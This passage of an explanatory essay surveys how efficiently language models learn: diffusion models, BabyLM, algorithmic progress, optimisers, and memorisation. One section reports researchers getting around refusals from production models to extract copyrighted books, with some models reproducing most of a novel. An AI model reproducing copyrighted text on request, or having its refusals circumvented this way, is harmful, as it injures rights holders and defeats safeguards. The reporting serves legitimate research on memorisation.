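Some researchers think left-to-right prediction itself is at fault. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all of them. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million tokens. With the largest dataset, the ordinary models did best after about 50 epochs and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. In Muennighoff's formula, the diffusion models' R* is about 500 instead of 15, so 100 epochs are worth 91 epochs of fresh text rather than 16. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute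 this to the random masks, which turn each repeat of a passage into a new exercise. However, earlier studies had found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation as ordinary models when both see their text only once.

But both kinds of model in this comparison used the customary weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated data. Xu and colleagues ran the comparison again with models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. At the customary setting, diffusion won by 3.60 to 3.88. With strong weight decay the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the ordinary one to 3.42. (The figure for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss, so this is roughly a tie.)

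*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from benchmark scores. The team trained models for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six tests and the diffusion model 48.1%. An ordinary model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, averaged 51.3%. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping next-token prediction gave nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the masking.

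Xu and colleagues found that adding masking to a well-regularised ordinary model still helps a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. That gain is useful but much smaller than originally claimed. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a badly tuned ordinary model.

### The comparison with children

People are the usual evidence that learning from far less data is possible. A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words while growing up. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees about 150,000 times as many, and K2, trained on 22 trillion, sees about 220,000 times as many. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, so the ratios in words are perhaps a quarter lower. Even if a tenfold saving like Slowrun's carried over in full, the ratio of 150,000 would fall only to 15,000.

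The ratio exaggerates the gap, however, because a frontier model learns far more facts, languages and programming than any child. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns, as the BabyLM Challenge has done since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the latest round, which has standard tracks limited to 100 million and 10 million words and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants can use as much computation as they like but may go through the text at most ten times, which would rule out the long Slowrun recipes.

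*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for models trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules. The organisers' baseline, a GPT-2 model, picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74.7% of the time. The best of the new models, which learns how to divide words into pieces as it trains, managed 78.2%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, the baseline scored 54.4% and the new model 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. On a test of keeping track of where objects are, they scored 16.9% and 22.3%, where guessing gives 20%. So 100 million words, roughly what a child gets, is enough for a fair amount of grammar but very little else, at least with these methods.

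Many of the stronger entries don't rely on next-token prediction alone. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track fills in masked words and changes its masking during training. In Song, Qian and colleagues' *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which allowed up to 102 million words, the overall winner also learned to predict how each word is pronounced. These are sensible improvements, but nothing in them suggests a thousandfold reduction in the data needed.

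Ilya Sutskever considers this gap the most basic problem with current models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each move. He thinks people have a better way of learning.

One reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received at least as many bytes through the eyes as a large model's training text contains. The BabyLM scores give this some support, since the models do worst on things a child can learn by watching. But most of what a child sees is redundant, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk without needing trillions of words.

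Another reply is that evolution may have given children a great deal of structure, so a child should be compared with a model that has already had some of its training. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. He finds it much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which people learn from few examples even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Evolution could have supplied a general ability to learn such things, but that ability would itself be a better learning method, which is what Sutskever says the models lack.

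## How much better architectures and optimisers have helped

Besides an objective and data, the recipe needs a network design (the architecture) and a rule for turning gradients into weight changes (the optimiser). If researchers were still finding large improvements to these every year, the current versions could hardly be close to the best. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of published models and concluded that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain, however, most of it seemed to come from a single invention, the transformer, whose advantage kept growing as developers trained larger models.

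### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute saving |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling vectors to a standard size before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
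| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to mark where each token stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear function in the feed-forward step | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These savings don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, to get something like the transformer of 2017, they expected a 3.55× loss of efficiency and measured 1.33×. Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other, so replacing one with an old version does more damage than replacing them all. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9× at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts layers (in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks) brings the total to about 76×, which leaves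 a factor of 290 to explain.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. The reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTMs and −0.093 for the transformers, so the gain is in the exponent. The factor by which a transformer cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Every thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore makes that factor about seven times larger.

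At a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the saving was 7.9×. At a loss of 4.4 it was 29×, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77×. The 29× figure also involves some extrapolation, because the fitted formula implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 operations to reach that loss, about ten times as many as the largest LSTM training run used. An earlier version of the paper had 6×, 28× and 91×, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

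Another gain that grew with scale came from better dividing compute between model size and training text. A 2020 scaling law from OpenAI implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times. The older rule wastes little compute in small runs but increasingly more in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the waste at 3.7× for the training runs of 2023, using the Chinchilla constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. With the refit constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4×.

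When the results are extrapolated to those runs, the switch to transformers gives a gain of 352×, the better division of compute 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×, which multiply to about 3,360×. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, and the lower figure comes from a later revision. Neither figure is precise, since changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 22,000× estimate, broadly accepts the argument but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from such small experiments.

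The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The team passed gradients back through only 32 tokens, left out later variants, and had little research to draw on for tuning LSTMs at scale. So the size of the gap is very uncertain, though a gap that grows with scale fits the history well enough.

### Refinements since 2017

Changes to the architecture since then have affected the exponent much less. The reconstructed 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. If the difference is real, it would multiply the saving by only 1.8 over a millionfold scale-up. Plain gradient descent with momentum gave nearly the same exponent as AdamW, although its training was less stable.

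Mixture-of-experts layers may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the gain over an ordinary transformer grows with compute. One estimates a 7× gain at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20× at 10^20. These estimates are too far apart to trust either one, but together they suggest that at least one refinement since 2017 has changed the slope of the scaling curve.

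In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the corrected division of compute. He counts better data, engineering for particular chips, and methods that allow longer context windows separately. As a check, he uses nanochat, the small training program that was the baseline for Slowrun. It can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 2.5× from engineering and 5× from the learning algorithm. The split is a guess, but it shows how costs could fall this much without large advances in the algorithm.

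One commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. Another thought that experiments this small would miss improvements that matter at scale. Gundlach replied that many of the untested methods fell outside the period the paper was meant to explain. Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5× to 10×. Byrnes still thinks the history supports a general rule that once people settle on an approach to machine learning, they quickly get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. He does not apply this rule to a switch from one approach to another.

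That exception matters because small returns from refining a design are evidence that the design is near its own best, but only weak evidence about other designs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which many variants of the LSTM brought little benefit. Someone reading it at the time could have concluded that sequence models were near their limit, but the transformer appeared the following year.

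Forethought gives a reason to think that another improvement of this kind wouldn't stay hidden for long. If nobody had invented the transformer until now, even a badly built first version would beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would notice. The same should hold for any rival with a steeper curve, as long as somebody trains it at a large enough scale.

### Rivals that match the transformer

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the cost of each new token grows with the length of the text. Several newer designs go back to a memory of fixed size. In the simplest form, one number in that memory changes like this:

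h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t · x_t

Here x_t comes from the current token, a_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, and b_t sets how much of the new input to add. If a_t is always 0.9, something stored ten tokens ago is at 35% of its original strength. In Mamba, a "state-space" model, the network computes both settings from the current token, so it can keep a name and ignore filler words. RWKV keeps a running sum of keys multiplied by values, and older entries fade. The xLSTM adds two things to the old LSTM: a larger memory that also stores key–value pairs, and gates that can revise stored information more sharply.

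The old LSTM was slow to train because each step had to wait for the result of the one before. The formula above avoids this. Two steps in a row, a_2(a_1h + u_1) + u_2, equal (a_2a_1)h + (a_2u_1 + u_2), which has the same form as one step. A chip can therefore combine steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process a long passage in parallel. (The xLSTM also has a second kind of layer for which this doesn't work.)

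With a few billion parameters, these designs have roughly matched transformers of the same size on loss and on many standard benchmarks. They do worse on tasks that need exact recall, such as copying a long string or finding one entry in a long list, because a fixed-size memory can't hold an unlimited amount of text. Adding some attention layers removes most of this weakness. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a hybrid of this kind, and the AI company Magic compared it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an attention-based model, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Nemotron scored 0.203 bits per byte on private code and 0.406 on recent research papers, compared with 0.202 and 0.404 for DeepSeek. Nemotron used about a third less training compute, though the two models also had different training data.

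If such different designs reach the same loss, perhaps the data sets the limit. James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 blog post that models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up behaving in nearly the same way, whatever their architecture. Data certainly matters more than the attention given to architectures suggests. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

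Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model recipes from 2019 to 2025 on text collections from the same years, with up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The yearly rate they report for both together compounds to about 15× over the six years, well below the 44× from multiplying the two separate savings. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn mediocre text as well as good text.

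None of this establishes a shared limit. Kim and colleagues' distillation result contradicts a strong reading of Betker's claim, since a different training method gave a network of the same size a clearly lower loss from the same original text. Equal performance at one scale can also be misleading. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the transformer meet at around 10^13 operations when extended downwards, so a comparison at that scale would have made the two designs look equally good.

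The rival architectures also learn by gradient descent on the same objective as the transformer, and many keep large feed-forward layers. Their designers typically adjust a new design until it matches a transformer, so published rivals perform about as well as transformers partly because they were selected to. Their similar performance is still good evidence that full attention in every layer isn't essential. Any limit they share with the transformer could come from the data, but it could equally come from the objective or from gradient descent itself.

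### What optimisers do to a gradient

Plain gradient descent moves a weight with a gradient of 0.001 a thousand times less than one with a gradient of 1. AdamW evens out these steps by keeping, for each weight, a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Ignoring weight decay, it moves the weight by η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If the gradients are steady, m/√v is close to 1 in size for both weights, so they move about equally far. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

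AdamW treats every weight separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix that acts on whole vectors. Suppose the gradient for a tiny layer is the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). AdamW's first step replaces this with a matrix of ones multiplied by the learning rate. That changes the layer's response to the input (1, 1) but not to the input (1, −1), because the contributions cancel. The gradient did contain a signal for the second input, but it was 19 times weaker than the signal for the first.

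Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps the weak signal. It writes the gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths, here 1.9 and 0.1. It then sets every strength to 1, which makes the update UVᵀ. In this example UVᵀ is the identity matrix, so the update changes the response to both inputs by the same amount.

Second-order optimisers use curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. In a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, plain gradient descent must take small steps to avoid bouncing between the sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. Newton's method corrects for the difference in steepness by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. But a single 5,120-by-5,120 layer has 26 million weights, so its matrix of second derivatives would have about 7 × 10^14 entries. Sophia therefore estimates only the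 diagonal of this matrix. Shampoo builds two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices from past gradients and multiplies the new gradient on each side by an inverse power of one of them. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo's matrices define. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update reduces to UVᵀ, the same as Muon's.

Researchers have often claimed that their new optimisers train models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many had compared against a badly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in one widely copied setup made AdamW up to twice as fast. The team tuned eleven optimisers separately on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and measured how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss as the others.

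The matrix-based optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, did best. Their speed-up over AdamW was at most 1.4× for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Sophia gave no significant speed-up on the models below half a billion parameters.

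Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the speedup declines with scale. The best learning rate and weight decay depend on a network's width, and the rule differs between optimisers. When they applied the right rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, an advantage that quickly vanished under the wrong rules. These comparisons are sensitive to small differences in loss because loss falls so slowly with compute. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute.

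Neither team found an advantage that grows with model size. Wen and colleagues saw larger gains when small models trained on more text per parameter, so an advantage in very long training runs remains possible. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. On present evidence, the gain is a constant factor of 1.4 at best. That is worth a lot of money in frontier training, but it doesn't suggest that AdamW was limiting the recipe much.

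Automated search has done no better so far. Lion came from a program that searched through possible update rules written as short formulas. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses the averaged gradient only to choose the direction, which saves memory because it doesn't need AdamW's second average. Its creators claimed that it outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. In the tests of Wen and colleagues, it was at most 5% slower than AdamW, but the gap widened as models grew. A search like this has to test many candidates with little compute each, so it tends to select what works in small experiments and is poorly suited to finding an exponent gain. Lion still starts from the ordinary gradient, as do all the optimisers above, so these comparisons don't show how a completely different learning rule would do.

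### Estimates of yearly progress

Published estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 1.3× to 20× a year. They differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | about 1.3× | Core learning algorithm since 2018 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Public recipes and data together, small models, easy benchmarks |
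| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Identified methods, relative to an LSTM, at growing scale |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | Pretraining performance of published models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and others (2025) | 6× | Capabilities of released models, mostly from pretraining |
| Scher (2025) | 16× (median), 20× (overall guess) | Least training compute that reaches a given capability |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's review. Estimates based on capabilities include gains from better data, and some from post-training and distillation. If a small model learns from a large model's text, the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. The estimates are also statistically fragile. Laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× has a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, and Scher gives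 an 80% range of 2× to 200× around a guess of 20×.

The size of the gain also depends on the scale at which it is measured. According to Forethought, the earlier version of Gundlach's paper implied a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did, but only 155× if every training run had stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the 155× also comes from the transformer. Because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, training a larger transformer counts as progress when the LSTM is the baseline, even if nobody invents anything.

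Ho's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. He is uneasy with it because it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some engineering work twice, such as restoring the efficiency lost when a company buys and connects more chips. The compute needed to reach a given benchmark score may be falling as fast as 10× a year, but that doesn't mean architectures and optimisers are improving at that rate.

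### Magic's claim of a 50-fold saving

The largest recent claim comes from Magic, which announced in September 2026 that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations. The company credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. To test each change, it trains three models, the largest using 100 times as much compute as the smallest, and keeps the change if a curve fitted to the results suggests a benefit at scale. Many ideas that help tiny models failed this test.

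Magic compared the models on text that it had kept out of its own training data, using bits per byte to remove the effect of different tokenisers. The estimated saving relative to DeepSeek was 48× on private code, 45× on research papers and 127× on worked mathematics solutions. It was 120× on computer science papers but 21× on mathematics papers. The saving on the mathematics solutions was only 15× relative to Nemotron 3 Ultra.

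Magic made these measurements itself, on a model it hasn't released. The code came from its own repository and from start-ups whose code it had bought, and another company's model wrote the mathematics solutions. Magic chose its training data to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news, so part of the saving may reflect a narrower aim. It asked an outside company, Fireworks, to check the rival models' scores, but reports no such check of its own model's scores.

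After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that roughly matched DeepSeek's loss solved 31% of 400 private competition problems, and a version with ten times the compute solved 72%. The finished DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, though it had presumably received far more reinforcement learning.

Outsiders could test the basic claim by running Magic's model on new text of their own choosing, across many subjects. To confirm the saving in compute, they would also need the model's size, the number of training tokens, and a record of any training text written by larger models. Magic has published only the product of the first two. Training the old and new designs on identical data would then separate the effect of the architecture and optimiser from the effect of the text. If most of the 50× saving remained, Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× since 2018 would be far too low, and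 the recipe would have had much more room for improvement than the published comparisons suggest.

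## How much large models memorise

A large model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word, although that part can include entire books. Its weights also have to hold everything else it learns, such as the rules of grammar. Weights that store particular passages aren't available for more general skills, so heavy memorisation would mean that gradient descent on language modelling wastes capacity. It would also support critics who suspect that models mostly replay text they have seen.

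### Measuring memorisation

The usual test for memorisation is verbatim extraction. A researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The test is easy to run, but a model can sometimes pass it through skill rather than memory. For example, a model that gives all 31 digits of 2^100 may have memorised them or worked them out.

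Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model does on an example because that example was in its training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it, for a text x, as

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

If models trained with a web page predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 45%, the page's memorisation score is the difference, 0.15. A page that only repeats well-known proverbs scores close to zero, because models trained without it learn the proverbs elsewhere. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the experiments used 400 models, and the highest scores went to unconventional text such as tables, bullet lists and passages in capitals. Training hundreds of frontier models for one measurement would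 be far too expensive.

### Bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. A reference model represents general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and 90 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it.

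With real text, the estimate of how much a model has memorised depends on the choice of reference model. Random strings avoid this problem. Morris and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. The strings have no patterns to learn, so no model can average fewer than 11 bits per token on new ones. If a model averages fewer on the strings it trained on, it must have stored information about them.

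They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes and added up the bits saved. The models stored small sets completely. With larger sets, the total rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 whole strings. Across all the models, the limit averaged 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, since gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data.

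The number of bits memorised per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from experiments with made-up facts. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than any of the models used to estimate the 3.6 figure.

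Once a set of random strings exceeds a model's capacity, the model has to store less about each string. Real text offers another way to save space, because passages have things in common. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. The model's loss on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the set exceeded it. One explanation is that a model without room to store passages separately has to store what they share, which also helps it predict new text.

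Models trained on the largest datasets still sometimes completed a training passage exactly, but they did so about as often for passages that were not in the training data. The exact completions therefore came from good prediction rather than memorisation.

### The sum for a large model

Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues use as an example of current practice. At 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold

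8 × 10^9 × 3.6 = 2.9 × 10^10 bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

The 8-billion-parameter model's capacity works out to about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Storing text exactly takes over a thousand times more. Chinchilla's predicted loss implies about 2.84 bits per token, even when general knowledge of language is used to compress the text. If the 8-billion-parameter model used its entire capacity for verbatim passages, it could store about 10 billion tokens, or one in every 1,500 it was trained on.

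This conclusion doesn't depend much on the extrapolation from tiny models. A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the model could store only about one token in 330. Most of what it learned from an average page must therefore be patterns that many pages share.

### Recovering whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The models' weights are public, so the team could compute the exact probability that a model would continue 50 tokens of a book with the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token across the 50 tokens.

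As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training. In one novel, none of the roughly 62,000 passages came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The most probable of the rest had odds of about one in ten quadrillion.

The team moved through each book ten characters at a time and recorded its coverage, the share of the text that fell within at least one extracted passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, coverage of the first Harry Potter book was 96.3%. But when they drew passages at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from the same model. The table gives coverage at a stricter threshold of 1% for three models whose training data included Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel whose author was suing Meta.

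| Model | First Harry Potter book | *Sandman Slim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Every coverage test begins with 50 correct tokens, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can produce a book from start to finish. To test that, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of Harry Potter and repeatedly fed its output back to it. They used beam search, which tracks several probable continuations instead of committing to one token at a time. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they added the number of the next one. This produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

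Companies train their deployed models to refuse such requests and often filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. To rule out chance matches, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order.

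Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures don't rank the models by how much they memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so a typical book would probably yield less.

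These studies can still miss text that a model has stored. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%.

### Why some books and not others

A model can store an average of 0.002 bits per token and still hold a complete copy of Harry Potter, because it doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. The book has about 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens, which come to about 300,000 bits at 2.84 bits per token. A model with 70 billion parameters holds about 250 billion bits at an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, so the book would take up slightly more than a millionth of its capacity.

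By the same estimate, 200,000 books of that length would take up a quarter of the model's capacity, so Books3 would fit if the model had little else to learn. But the model must use the same capacity to learn from trillions of other tokens, and whether it memorises a given book depends on how often it trains on that book's text.

Repetition is the most likely reason that models memorise some books more than others. Popular books appear on the web in many copies, excerpts and quotations, and training on these has the same effect as training on the book for extra epochs. Cooper and colleagues found signs of this in Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce only the widely copied quotations in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

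A book's popularity can't fully explain how much of it a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size, covered 3.9% and 5.8%. Meta may have had more copies of the book in its training data, or trained on some of that data more times, but outsiders can't check this without the training records.

The two measures of memorisation also give different results for repeated text. If a model is trained on a thousand copies of a passage, removing one copy hardly affects its predictions, so the counterfactual memorisation of that copy is close to zero even though the model can reproduce the passage word for word.

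### When memorising is necessary

A good learner may have to memorise some of its training data, even though knowing a novel word for word is useless for most tasks. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this is true whenever rare cases make up a large share of the data.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from n labelled photographs, and one of them shows an odd-looking brown bird labelled "wren". Remembering that label will improve the program's accuracy if about one in n future birds looks like this, but not if such birds almost never appear again. One photograph isn't enough to determine which is true, so the program has to remember both kinds of example to avoid missing the useful ones.

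Feldman proved that each one-off example a learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error. Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to a kind seen exactly once in training. He worked through a case with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples and ten possible labels, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In that case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine-tenths of them wrong, so its error goes up by

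0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, so refusing to memorise makes the error rate almost half as large again.

The proof concerns classification, and it assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is and that remembering one example helps with others of its kind. Most importantly, it assumes that the learner can't work out the label from the rest of the data. A better learner might recognise the brown bird as a wren from the shape of its beak, and then it wouldn't need to memorise that photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023) points out a drawback of memorising rare cases, which is that a learner can't tell useful ones from mislabelled or worthless ones.

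For a language model, the closest equivalent is an isolated fact, such as the name of a small company's chief executive. The model can't work out the name from general patterns, so it must store it to answer from memory. But it doesn't need to store the wording of the page where the name appeared. Feldman's argument therefore supports storing many rare facts but does little to justify storing the text of novels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases also helps because a model can combine them in new ways.

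However, memorising many facts takes many parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes over the data, to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

### The cognitive core

A model that can look facts up needs to store fewer of them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who wrote nanochat, thinks developers should take advantage of this. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the methods of thinking that make it intelligent, and that the knowledge partly gets in the way. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods, which he calls the "cognitive core". In a post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he describes a model with a few billion parameters that keeps as little encyclopaedic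 knowledge as possible.

His example is the code of nanochat, which he wrote in an unusual style. He says coding models kept misunderstanding it because they had "too much memory" of how people normally do things (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The example is a real problem, but it comes from a general pattern rather than from memorisation in either sense defined above. A model learns the usual way of writing a training program from thousands of programs, and it would still predict that way if it couldn't recite any of them, so deleting stored passages wouldn't fix the problem. The case for saving space is stronger, because rare facts seem to need many parameters. But a model needs some information about a subject to identify what to look up.

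Karpathy thinks models must get larger before a smaller model can hold just the core. In a July 2024 post reproduced by Willison (2024), he wrote that the training data "entangles" demonstrations of thinking with knowledge, and that larger models must first help rewrite the data into a better form.

### Removing memorised text from the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) tests how separate memory and reasoning already are inside a trained model. It uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

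Suppose a small move in one direction raises the loss on each of a thousand passages by 0.1, because they all rely on the same mechanism. A move of the same size in a second direction raises the loss on one memorised passage by 5 and doesn't affect the others. The second direction is much sharper for that passage, but its average increase over all the passages is only 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the first. Directions that look nearly flat on average are therefore good candidates for where memorised passages are stored.

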